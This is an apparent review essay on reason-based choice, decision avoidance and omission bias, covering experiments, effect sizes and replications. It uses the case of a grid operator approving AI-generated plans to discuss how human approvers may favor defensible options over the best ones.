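# Reason-based choice and decision avoidance when tradeoffs are difficult

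## Hard tradeoffs and the people who approve plans

Reason-based choice is a theory of how people decide when no option is best on every count. It holds that they look for a reason that would justify one of the options, to themselves or to others, and tend to hold off when they cannot find one. Decision avoidance is the broader term for postponing a choice, failing to act, or accepting things as they stand. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied both for decades, mostly with consumer goods, small gambles and imagined medical or legal cases. The research has recently become useful for another purpose, because AI systems now write plans that people must approve. An approver may have to choose among several plans, none of them best in every respect, and then answer for the result. This raises the question of whether she will pick the best plan overall or the one that is easiest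 to defend.

### Options, attributes and dominance

An option is anything a person could choose, including nothing. Attributes are the features that differ between options and matter to the chooser. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an experiment in which students imagined choosing between two flats. One cost $290 a month and was 25 minutes from campus; the other cost $350 and was 7 minutes away. This is a hard tradeoff because each flat is better on one attribute and worse on the other. Other students chose between the $290 flat and one that cost $330 and was also 25 minutes away. Here the cheaper flat dominates, meaning it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one.

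A student can choose between the second pair of flats without knowing how many dollars a minute is worth to her. Choosing between the first pair depends on that rate of exchange, and a student who does not know her own rate is in decision conflict. Conflict differs from uncertainty about consequences, because she could know everything about both flats and still not know which she would rather have.

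Value maximisation, the standard theory of choice, does not allow for this condition. *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) describes the theory as assuming that the chooser reduces each option's attributes to a single number, its utility, before choosing. She then takes the option with the highest number. The theory requires only that she choose as if she had made this calculation, which gives experimenters two rules they can test.

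If people maximise value, adding an option cannot raise the share who choose none. Suppose a shopper would rather buy a Sony CD player than leave the shop without one. If the shop adds an Aiwa player, she may switch to it, but she has no reason to leave with nothing, because she can still buy the Sony. The same reasoning applies to every shopper, so the share who buy nothing can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. This is a case of what economists call regularity, the principle that adding options cannot increase the share of people who choose any existing option. Shafir and colleagues state that the principle applies only if the new option carries no new and relevant information. A second bargain, for example, might suggest that bargains are common and that another shop is worth visiting, and a shopper who leaves for that reason is still maximising value.

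The other rule, procedure invariance, is that equivalent questions should get the same answer. When there are two options, "which do you want?" and "which do you refuse?" are equivalent, so the percentage who choose an option and the percentage who reject it should add up to 100. The rule also covers matching, in which a person fills in a missing figure, such as a rent, to make two options equally good. If she later has to choose between them, she should not systematically prefer either one.

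### Where AI plans come in

In an invented case, a grid operator, who keeps an electricity network within safe limits, is reviewing three plans. Plan A brings a large benefit and a small chance of a serious failure. Plan B brings a smaller benefit and a smaller chance of failure. Plan C changes nothing, so it brings no benefit and adds no risk. AI systems wrote A and B. The operator is an approver because she may accept, refuse or postpone, and she is accountable for what she does. No plan dominates, because each plan with a larger benefit also carries a larger risk.

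The case is close to existing practice. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. The tool sets out a range of options with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation that the control-room operator can only accept or reject. This is meant to let operators use their own expertise without relying on the tool too much or ignoring it. An earlier design, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), gives the operator a ranked list. She tests candidate actions in a simulation and confirms one, and the designers leave the final decision to her to preserve human control and accountability.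 The two formats probably pose different problems for her. A ranking gives her a ready-made reason to choose the top action, whereas with a list of pros and cons she still has to resolve the tradeoff herself.

Eric Drexler, in *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, gives the general form of such arrangements and calls it the open agency model. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that holds its own goals, makes its plans internally, perhaps in secret, and carries them out. In an open agency the work divides into roles:

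- People state goals, and generative models respond with many different plans, most of which nobody will use.
- Other, independent models compare and criticise the plans and so help to select one.
- Agents with bounded tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan in small steps.
- Separate monitors watch the results, and their findings guide revisions.

When Drexler wrote, he could say that large language models were not goal-seeking agents. That premise is now dated, since Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include systems that act autonomously over many steps among those that people must oversee. Drexler's model does not depend on that premise, though, because it describes roles and relationships without specifying what sort of system fills each role.

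Drexler's design gives the human chooser considerable help. She sets the goals and can change them, she has alternatives to compare and critics who did not write the plans, and the plans exist as documents outside the model that produced them. Drexler says much less about what happens when two good plans survive the critics and each is better on something that matters. He does remark that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them is a sensible guard against hidden intentions, but it also favors plans that are easy to explain, and the easiest plan to explain may not do the most good.

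Law pushes in the same direction as design. Gaube and colleagues note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and they warn that bad arrangements can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, report four conditions that other researchers have proposed for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct, and fitting intentions. An operator who understands all three plans and has full authority over them meets most of these conditions, but she may lack fitting intentions if she mainly wants to avoid criticism.

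### Four ways of responding

*The psychology of doing nothing* (Anderson, 2003) reviewed four kinds of decision avoidance: deferral, status quo bias, omission bias, and inaction inertia, which is the tendency to pass up a decent opportunity after missing a better one. A slightly different division is more useful for an approver, because two of the ways she can avoid a decision are not on that list and look like ordinary decisions.

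She can defer by asking the systems for a fourth plan, waiting for tomorrow's forecast, or sending everything back. The grid stays as it is while she waits, which an observer might mistake for choosing Plan C, but she may still approve Plan A tomorrow.

She can also keep the status quo by deciding on C. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, define the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, point out that this combines two separate tendencies, a preference for the present state and a reluctance to act. The two usually lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices if the control software will carry out Plan A at six o'clock unless the operator objects, because she must then act to keep the grid as it is. An operator who prefers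 the present arrangement will object, while one who dislikes acting will let Plan A run. The second operator shows omission bias if she judges harm from her silence as more acceptable than equal harm from her command.

Delegation is different again because somebody still makes the decision now. The operator passes the plans to a supervisor, or tells the AI system to use its own first choice. Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, found in eight experiments that people hand over difficult choices whether or not the choice is important and whether or not the other person is an expert. Their participants wanted to avoid responsibility for a wrong choice, not only a poor outcome. Approvers choose on behalf of others, which seems to make people more likely to delegate. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports further experiments by Steffel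 and her collaborators in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else.

The operator may also approve Plan B because it will be the easiest to justify if anyone asks. This response is the hardest to detect, because she has not delayed, refused or handed over the decision, and B may well be the best plan too. Researchers therefore look for cases in which an option becomes easier to justify while its value stays the same. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) used one such case, the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option raises the share of people who choose the option that dominates it. In the grid example, the inferior option would be a Plan B2 with the same benefit as B and a higher chance of failure. Adding B2 would not improve B, but it would let the operator justify B by pointing out that it is clearly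 better than another available plan.

### What "best" has to mean

If the operator's choice alone cannot show whether she picked the best plan or the most defensible one, it has to be checked against something else. Ritov and Baron treat rationality as whatever method best achieves a person's goals, and by that standard the best plan is the one that does most for the operator's aims. Those aims must be settled before she reads the three plans. Otherwise she could choose B because it is easy to defend, then conclude that her aims were always the ones B serves. She could do this without being dishonest, since Shafir and colleagues argue that people often lack well-established values and construct their preferences when asked for them.

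There is evidence that people change their criteria to suit the AI outputs they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), developers did this while grading language model outputs, so their grades were not an independent measure of quality. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) faced the same problem when it tested whether a tuned system produced better research ideas in a second round. Higher ratings could have meant better ideas or more lenient raters. To account for this, the study had people rate control ideas in both rounds and subtracted any change in those ratings from the second-round scores of the AI ideas.

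Reading plans also teaches people what they care about. The developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* refined their criteria by engaging with outputs, and Plan A might alert the operator to a kind of failure she had never considered. She can then amend her aims, provided she records the change and judges all the plans again by the new version, as a teacher regrades earlier essays after changing the marking scheme. Her aims also need to state how much risk she would accept for a given benefit. A list such as "cheap, safe and reliable" doesn't make that tradeoff any easier, because she could argue that every plan on her desk serves it.

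### Reading the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from between-subject designs, in which each participant sees one version of a problem and researchers compare the groups. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, used this design for the CD players. Shafir and colleagues report that when 121 students imagined passing a one-day sale with a popular Sony at $99, 34% said they would wait and learn more about the models. When the sale also included a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169, 46% of another 124 students said they would wait. When the Sony was instead paired with an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, 24% of 62 students said they would wait. The rise from 34% to 46% breaks the rule that adding an option should not make people more likely to wait, unless the students inferred something from the better Aiwa about their chances of a good deal elsewhere.

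This design cannot identify which students would have changed their minds, because each student saw only one version. The advantage is that students cannot notice the comparison and try to be consistent. Shafir and colleagues observe that people generally obey the rules of rational choice once they can see that a rule applies. Like the students, an approver sees only one set of plans and never learns what she would have done with another.

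To compare experiments that measured different things, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.5, about 69% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Results reported as percentages have to be converted to d. In the CD study, the odds of waiting were 0.85 with two good players (46 to 54) and 0.52 with one (34 to 66). The ratio of these odds is 1.65, and multiplying its natural logarithm, 0.50, by 0.55 gives a d of about 0.28. That is a modest effect, but a shift of 12 people in every hundred would matter in a control room.

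The study's published percentages and group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly zero to 24 points. If the true difference is 12 points, an experiment of that size will reach statistical significance only about half the time, and an 80% chance requires about 260 people in each group. Small studies do the most harm when journals publish mainly significant results. These studies tend to reach significance when chance has enlarged the difference, so published effects tend to be too large, and a few may be due entirely to chance.

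Preregistered replications are the main remedy. Researchers repeat an earlier study, usually with many more participants, after publicly committing to a method and analysis, so they cannot try several analyses and keep the one that gives the result they want. Several well-known findings about hard tradeoffs have failed to replicate under these conditions. Failed replications require as much care to interpret as successful ones. An effect close to zero with a narrow confidence interval in a large sample is strong evidence against the original claim, but a result that just misses significance in a small sample is weak evidence. A replication may also fail because its materials are dated, such as a discounted CD player that no longer tempts many students.

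### Four explanations

Researchers offer four main accounts of what people do with hard tradeoffs. Shafir and colleagues hold that people choose the option for which they can find a compelling reason, and wait or search further when no option has one. Ritov and Baron put more weight on action itself, arguing that people prefer to do nothing because they expect a bad outcome to feel worse if they caused it by acting. A third account is that it can be rational to delay or to choose a defensible option, because waiting may bring information worth the delay and because blame harms the person who bears it. A calculation on Plans A, B and C can test this claim. The most hopeful account is that people who expect to justify a decision think harder and more self-critically about it beforehand, and so choose better.

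## The view that people choose the option they can give reasons for

Shafir and colleagues begin with how people ordinarily deliberate. Someone deciding between two jobs tries to think of reasons for and against each one, and seldom tries to estimate each job's overall value. On the reason-based view, these reasons determine the choice, whereas under value maximisation a calculation of overall value determines it and the reasons only describe that calculation. If the reason-based view is right, someone whose reasons don't settle the choice may have no such calculation to use instead.

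### From conflict to choice

The grid operator has a good reason to approve each plan and a good reason to refuse it, because Plan A has the larger benefit and Plan B the smaller chance of failure. She could compare two numbers, but she has no obvious way to subtract one reason from another. On this view, she therefore looks for a further consideration that favors one plan. It may be about the plans themselves, such as that safety matters more than savings, or about the whole set, such as that B lies between two extremes. If she finds a compelling one, she chooses that plan, feels confident in her choice and can use the same reason to explain it to a supervisor. Otherwise she waits, asks for more options or leaves the grid as it is, much as some students put off buying a CD player when a second good one went on sale.

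Her search for reasons helps form her preference, so describing the plans differently, or asking her which to refuse instead of which to approve, can bring different reasons to mind and change her choice.

Some of the best support comes from experiments that changed the reasons but not the options. Shafir and colleagues describe one in which 113 business students at Berkeley chose between MBA programs at Northwestern and UCLA. Each student could see a previous respondent's choice, supposedly because the school was saving paper. When that person had picked Northwestern without explanation, 43% of students picked it too. When the person had added "I have many relatives in the Chicago area", only 23% did. The second group had read a reason for choosing Northwestern that did not apply to them. A sceptic could reply that an unexplained choice works as a mild recommendation, which the remark about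 relatives cancels.

A second experiment is harder to explain in that way. When a brand of cake mix came with an offer to buy a collector's plate, which most people did not want, the share of people choosing it over a similar brand fell from 31% to 14%. Shoppers could ignore the offer, so it did not reduce the value of the cake mix. In a related study, people judged it harder to justify buying brands with worthless bonuses.

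### Inferior options and middle options

The same idea can also explain the attraction effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked students to choose between a six-pack of beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another at $2.80 with a rating of 75. A student may not know whether ten points of quality are worth an extra 90 cents. Suppose there is also a third beer at $3.10, rated 75. The $2.80 beer is clearly better than the third because it costs less and is just as good, but the $1.90 beer is not clearly better because its quality is lower. The student may still not know how much quality is worth to her, but she now has a definite reason to choose the $2.80 beer.

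Other students also saw a third beer, priced at $2.20 and rated 65, that only the cheap beer beat. The cheap beer's share was 31% when students saw only the original two, 43% when it beat the third beer, and 19% when the $2.80 beer beat the third beer instead. Few people want the inferior beer, but adding it changes how often they choose each of the other two.

The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it lies in the middle of the set. Shafir and colleagues report that 106 people split evenly between a Minolta camera at $170 and a better one at $240. Another 115 people could also choose a top model at $470. Of these, 57% took the $240 camera, and the rest divided about equally between the other two. A rise from 50% to 57% could be chance in groups of this size, but among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share taking the $240 model rose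 much more, from half to nearly three quarters. A value maximiser might trade up from the $240 camera to the $470 one, which would lower that share. But adding the $470 camera gives a value maximiser no reason to switch from the $170 camera to the $240 one. People had also reviewed the cameras beforehand, so they could not have learned anything about the market from the extra option. Adding it did, however, make the $240 camera a choice that avoids both the highest price and the lowest quality.

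### When students expected to justify themselves

If people choose by reasons, those who expect to be judged should rely more on reasons that others will accept. An audience may not share a student's view of how much quality is worth, but everyone can see that one beer costs less than another of the same quality. Simonson therefore predicted that the attraction effect would be stronger when people expected to have to justify their choices.

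He tested this with 372 marketing students at three universities. Half made their choices in confidence and left their names off the questionnaire. The others printed their names and initialled each page of choices. They had read that a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname, that the class would evaluate them, and that they might have to justify their decisions. Each pair of figures in the table below shows an option's share of choices, first when the added option was worse than its rival, then when the added option was worse than the option itself.

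| Option | Confidential choices | Choices the class would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, $1.90, quality 65 | 26% → 42% | 11% → 44% |
| Beer, $2.80, quality 75 | 57% → 67% | 53% → 87% |
| Car, 24 miles per gallon, ride quality 83 | 29% → 59% | 17% → 65% |
| Car, 33 miles per gallon, ride quality 73 | 31% → 69% | 34% → 83% |

The average gain was about 24 points in private and 41 points when students expected the class to judge them. Simonson also fitted a statistical model that allowed for how much each student said they cared about each attribute. In that model, an option's odds of being chosen were multiplied by about 3.2 in private (the exponential of 1.17) and about 5.0 before an audience (the exponential of 1.17 + 0.44) if it beat the added option. The second multiplier is 1.55 times the first, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.07 to 2.25, so the direction of the difference is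 better established than its size. The pressure was also mild, much less than an approver faces when an inquiry is certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students who had signed their names rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2, against 2.2 for the others.

The cheap beer is a complication because making choices public barely helped it. When it was clearly better than the third beer, its share was 42% in private and 44% in public, whereas the $2.80 beer gained 20 percentage points in the same position. Simonson suggests that students expected the class to respect a taste for quality. On this account, their guess about what the class valued influenced them more than the easy comparison with the third beer. Similarly, an operator who knows that her inspectors care mainly about blackouts could favor Plan B for that reason alone, even with no inferior plan on the list.

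Results for the compromise effect were less clear. Options gained an average of 17.5 points when they were in the middle, but the gain was hardly larger among students who expected to justify their choices. Expecting to do so had increased the effect in a pilot study with 147 students. It did so again at Simonson's own university, where students took the warning that they would have to justify their choices more seriously, but a result from one subgroup is weak support.

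A further study suggests why an audience might have less influence here. Simonson asked 100 other students to predict how the class would react to particular choices. They expected the class to criticize a student less for choosing an option that beat another, and they thought such a choice easier to justify. They also expected less criticism for choosing a middle option, but did not think it easier to justify, since it is not the best on anything. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy". An approver who wants a "defensible" plan may therefore take the middle one if she hopes that nobody will object, but may prefer a plan with one outstanding merit if she expects to argue her case.

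Some evidence on whether defensible choices are worse comes from 21 graduate students who thought aloud while choosing. One had rated the importance of a supermarket's distance as 10 out of 10 and its variety as 4. She first chose the nearest of three shops, but switched to a farther one after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than the third. Simonson found that when students chose an option that beat another, as she did, without first saying that one attribute mattered more, only 39% of their choices agreed with the importance ratings they had given beforehand. When they began by saying that one attribute mattered more, 82% agreed.

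This is close to the test that an approver's choice needs, because the students stated their aims before they saw the options. The test is still rough, because a rating of 10 for distance does not mean that a student would give up any amount of variety to save half a mile. She may have chosen well by her own tradeoff between the two, which nobody asked her to state.

### The holiday and the exam result

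Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, studied another way a reason can be missing. Students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, on an offer that expired the next day. Shafir and colleagues report that 54% of those who read that they had passed bought the holiday, as did 57% of those who read that they had failed. Among students who would not learn the result until the day after the offer expired, 32% bought the holiday and 61% paid a $5 fee to keep the offer open until they knew.

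On this interpretation, a student who has passed an exam wants a reward, and one who has failed wants consolation. Before learning the result, she has two possible reasons for the same choice but doesn't know which applies, so she pays for information that won't change her decision. Under value maximisation, people would pay for information only if it might change their decision.

Some students might have wanted the holiday only if they had passed, or only if they had failed. To check, Tversky and Shafir gave 123 other students both the passed and failed versions, and two thirds made the same choice in each. Only the remaining third had a good reason to wait for the result, whereas 61% of students who did not know their result paid to wait. This comparison is not decisive, however, because about 30% of students who already knew their result also paid to wait, perhaps to think it over. If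 a third of the other 70% waited because their choice depended on the result, roughly 54% would wait in all. The group that did not know had only 66 students, so 61% is not clearly more than 54%.

This reply is weaker against a second problem, which had no option to wait. Students imagined having already played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to play again. Of 98 students, 69% accepted after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% accepted when they did not know the result of the first gamble. Another version added $400 to both results of the first gamble, so nobody could end up behind. Students then had the same reason to play again whichever result they had got, and 73% of those who did not know the result accepted, about the same share as among those who did. If the pattern is real, it shows that lacking a reason, rather than uncertainty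 itself, puts people off.

The gamble pattern may not be real. In a preregistered study, *Replication*, Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated both problems and found the effect only for the holiday. That effect was somewhat larger than the original, with a Cramér's V of 0.30 against 0.22. Cramér's V runs from 0, when the version people read has no bearing on their choice, to 1, when it determines the choice. The effect therefore replicated in the problem that has a more ordinary explanation, but not in the gamble problem, which isolated the missing reason. An approver who waits for tomorrow's forecast may be waiting for a reason she doesn't need, but the holiday study alone can't establish that.

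### Numbers, pictures and drinks

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that the attraction effect depends on an artificial presentation in which every attribute is a number. Across 38 studies, they found the effect in four of five purely numerical cases and in none of 27 where people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or had it described in words.

Frederick and colleagues compared numerical and visual descriptions most directly with gambles. In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Adding a 28% chance of $30, which is plainly worse than the $33 gamble, raised the $33 gamble's share from 21% to 37%. When wheels with shaded areas replaced the percentages, the same addition moved the share from 34% to 35%. In another study, offering a watered-down grape drink alongside normal grape and cherry reduced the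 share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. They also repeated a well-known study in which people chose between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and adding an unattractive pen raised the Cross pen's share from 36% to 46%. They found no such effect among 518 people at a picnic, although these choices were hypothetical and some of the original participants had received what they chose.

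These results are hard to reconcile with an explanation based on reasons. Anyone who tastes the watered-down drink can say that normal grape is better, and by the logic of the beer example, this should make people more likely to choose normal grape over cherry.

Later work found the attraction effect with some pictures but not others. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed people photographs of a large and a small bottle of olive oil, both full. Adding a large bottle with less oil, at the same price as the full one, raised the full large bottle's share of choices from 42.5% to 69.9%. The effect reversed when the pictures differed in qualities such as color, which people do not see as more or less of something. Brendl and colleagues conclude that visible amounts make the effect more likely, much as numbers do. The results with shaded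 wheels do not fit this conclusion well, because a shaded area is also a visible amount.

The largest recent test is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose plan the journal accepted before the researchers collected the data. In the study, 2,293 people chose among everyday and expensive products, shown as tables of numbers or as bar graphs, in different layouts and orders. The effect was statistically significant in 23 of 24 conditions. People chose the option that was better than the added one about 1.5 times as often as its rival, where a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The effect was weaker with bar graphs and when the rival stood between the other two options. It was stronger for products taken from an earlier study with large effects than for new ones. The study used no photographs or drinks, so its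 results do not contradict the failures to find the effect with those materials.

Those failures should give an approver little reassurance. She will probably see plans for a power grid as estimates of cost, benefit and risk, the format in which the effect is most reliable. A system that writes many plans will also produce near-copies, some slightly worse than others. Removing every plan that another plan beats on all counts before she reads them would solve this problem, but it would not prevent the compromise effect, which doesn't require an inferior plan. Plan B already lies between A and C, and adding a Plan D with a greater benefit and a far greater risk than A would make A look moderate too.

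### Explanation or description

Shafir and colleagues concede that almost anything can count as a reason, so people can rationalise any decision afterwards. Asking people for their reasons does not solve this problem, since they are sometimes unaware of what influenced them and invent an explanation. Shafir and colleagues therefore use "reasons" to mean whatever factors affect a decision, whether or not the person could name them. With this definition, the theory does not depend on accurate self-reports, but the drawback is that a reason need not be anything a person would offer as a justification.

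The attraction effect illustrates the difficulty. Hasan and colleagues cite studies that found it in honeybees and slime moulds, which don't have to justify their choices to anyone. They also describe a model that produces the effect through attention alone. In that model, a chooser compares the options in pairs and gives more weight to comparisons between similar ones. Plan B resembles B2 and beats it, so B's total rises, while Plan A has no similar option to beat. The model can easily be extended to the effect of position, since people probably compare neighboring options more often. But the reason for preferring B to B2 is equally good wherever the two appear on the page, though a defender of the reason-based view could say that the operator has to notice it first.

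Simonson recognized that the theory needed predictions made in advance. He predicted the compromise effect and an effect of having an audience. The audience effect is harder to explain by attention, because an audience doesn't change the options or their positions. However, students who expected to justify their choices took 25.7 minutes to complete the questionnaire, compared with 23.0 for the others, and the longer inspection might itself have led to more comparisons. Simonson answers that people who expect others to judge them usually become less susceptible to features that are merely eye-catching.

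Attention and the search for reasons probably both affect choice. Seeing an option beside a worse one makes it look better, to people and apparently to bees, and people who must justify their choice can also cite the comparison as a reason. Reasons in the ordinary sense explain better than attention does why an audience influences choice and why the offer of an unwanted collector's plate deters buyers. They add least to the explanation of the attraction effect when people choose in private.

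An approver's written justification is therefore poor evidence of why she chose a plan. She may sincerely write that B had the best balance of benefit and risk when she in fact chose it because B2 was also on the list. A supervisor could check this better by giving other approvers the same plans without B2.

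## The view that people avoid blame and regret by not acting

On the reason-based view, the grid operator waits when she cannot find a compelling reason for Plan A or Plan B. Jonathan Baron, Ilana Ritov and the psychologists who study regret think she may not act even when she has found one. She could believe that Plan A would do the most good and still leave the grid alone, because she would feel worse, and be blamed more, for causing a blackout than for failing to prevent one.

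Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, trace this view to a 1982 experiment on regret by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about two investors with money in the same company. One switched to another company, the other considered switching but did not, and both lost the same amount. Participants thought the investor who had switched would feel more regret. Kahneman and Dale Miller later suggested that people find it easier to imagine not having done something than having done it, so the investor who switched can more easily imagine having avoided the loss. Someone who expects to feel more regret after acting has a motive to do nothing.

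### How much extra risk people accept

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, measured how strong this motive might be. They asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it completely but has fatal side effects. The students stated the highest death rate from the vaccine that the government should tolerate in a compulsory program. Any rate up to 9 would save lives, but only 9% of students went that high. Another 57% set a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no deaths, so they would let the disease kill ten children in every 10,000 rather than have the vaccine kill one. A fivefold increase in the vaccine's price barely changed the answers, so cost does not explain them.

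Students were much more tolerant when the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, and 47% then accepted the maximum risk, although the number of deaths was the same. They apparently objected more to the death of a child who would otherwise have lived than to deaths from the vaccine as such.

In a second experiment, 24 students imagined deciding whether to vaccinate their own one-year-old, who had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. On average, they would vaccinate if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000 children. The average student would therefore refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, accepting four extra deaths per 10,000 to avoid acting. Dividing 10 by a student's limit gives the number of flu deaths that student treated as equivalent to one death from the vaccine.

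| What students read about the vaccine or the flu | Average limit per 10,000 | Flu deaths equivalent to one vaccine death |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Only some children are vulnerable to the flu, and no test can identify them | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Only some children are vulnerable to the vaccine, and no test can identify them | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| The same, with a body chemical named as the cause | 3.2 | 3.1 |
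| The vaccine is harmless but sometimes fails to prevent flu | 7.1 | 1.4 |

The limits always referred to the overall death rate, so knowing that some children were more vulnerable should have made no difference. It made students more reluctant to vaccinate when the vulnerability was to the vaccine, but not when it was to the flu. The students do not seem to have assumed the worst about their own child, because in a later experiment a higher death rate among vulnerable children did not strengthen the effect. Ritov and Baron conclude that people want missing information before they act, even if nobody can get it, but do not feel the same need before doing nothing.

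If an AI system lists everything it does not know about Plan A, the operator may become less willing to approve it, even when the overall risk estimate already accounts for those unknowns. Leaving the grid alone also has unknown consequences, but she may give them little weight because she would not feel that she had caused them.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the answers that save the most lives are at the top of the scale. A student who misunderstood the question or answered carelessly could hardly err by answering too high, so most errors would look like reluctance to act. Ritov and Baron also asked the reverse question, how many flu deaths per 100,000 would persuade 40 students to use a vaccine that killed 10. The average answer was 2,584, which they call an immense bias, but a single answer of 100,000 would add 2,500 to that average.

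### Judging a tennis player and treating a patient

The theory also concerns blame. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 people about John, a club tennis player due to face a star named Ivan in a final. John knows Ivan is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's house dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. John wants Ivan to fall ill in every ending, but 65% of participants judged his silence less immoral than his recommendations, and only one participant judged it worse. In another story, a witness protects a neighbor by either lying to the police or staying silent, and 68% judged silence less bad than lying.

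Most participants who made this distinction said that John had done more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing. Spranca and colleagues reply that he could have prevented the illness in the other ending by speaking up, so the result depended on his choice in both endings. In a follow-up, they made his intention clearer by saying that he was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it. Of the 35 people who saw no difference in intention in at least one story, 12 still judged the action worse. This share is lower than before, but the wording of the questions had also changed.

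In another of their experiments, which is closer to an approver's task, 48 people rated two ways of dealing with an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. Treatment would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13% of comparisons, people rated doing nothing above treatment. When the percentages were reversed, so that doing nothing was safer, they rated treatment higher in only 2%. The preference for inaction appeared whether people imagined being the doctor, the patient or a public health official deciding for many patients.

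These figures are hard to reconcile with the vaccine study. A treatment risk of 15% against 20% is the same ratio as 7.5 vaccine deaths against 10 flu deaths. For the average limit to be 5.5, at least a third of the students must have set theirs at 7 or less, so they would have refused the vaccine at that ratio. The cases differ in other ways, but people probably look more reluctant to act when they set a limit than when they compare two options.

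### What later tests found

The original tennis study showed every ending to every participant, so people could see exactly what differed. In their preregistered replication, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) gave each of 313 people only one ending to each story. Those who read about a harmful action judged it more immoral than others judged the harmful silence (d = 0.45 in one story and 0.47 in the other). They also held the person more responsible (d between 0.40 and 0.53). The effect therefore does not depend on letting people compare the endings. But people also attributed more intention to the person who acted, which might explain some of the extra blame.

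The result for regret was the opposite, as participants thought that the person would feel slightly more regret after staying silent than after acting. But John and the witness wanted the harm they caused, and someone who deliberately makes a rival ill may seem less likely to be sorry afterwards. An approver who makes an honest mistake is more like the investor, so this apparent evidence against the theory is a poor guide to the regret she would expect to feel.

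*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles. The overall effect was g = 0.45, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14, less than a small effect, to 0.77, nearly a large one. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections. It was stronger for judgments of blame and morality than for decisions.

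That last difference matters because an approver makes the decision, but the people who review it afterwards assign the blame. She may be willing to act and still refuse a good plan because she correctly predicts how an inquiry would treat her if the plan failed. *The omission strategy* similarly argues that the pattern of moral judgment can explain the pattern of people's choices. If this is right, training approvers to weigh harms evenly will achieve little unless the people who judge them do the same.

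There is some evidence that people punish those they blame. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had 580 participants play games for real money in groups of five. In one version, a player could gain 40 units by making a victim lose 120, and two others could restore the victim's money by paying 40 between them. A bystander then proposed fines, which the victim could accept or reject. Bystanders preferred to fine the person who had taken the money, but they often also fined those who had let the loss stand. An approver who refuses a good plan can therefore expect less blame than one who approves a bad plan, but she may still be blamed.

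Credit for acting well might make up for some of this. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that people always judged an action more harshly than an omission when it led to the worse result. When it led to the better result, the difference shrank or reversed. Most of their experiments still showed an overall bias towards omissions. So if Plan A goes well, the operator may get a little more credit than if she had done nothing and the result had been good, but probably not enough to offset the extra blame if it goes badly.

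### Whether this is an omission bias at all

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccination studies had shown neither a general reluctance to act nor a bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to decide about a vaccine whose risks equalled those of the disease. People with an omission bias would refuse it, while people who cared only about the risks would have no preference. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. In further experiments, they identified problems with the earlier measures that could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they did not.

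They did find that expected regret mattered. Some people expected to feel worse if the vaccine did harm, others if the disease did, and each group tended to choose the option they expected to regret less. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. On this account, researchers predicting what the operator will do should ask which failure she would regret more, rather than assume it is the one she caused by acting.

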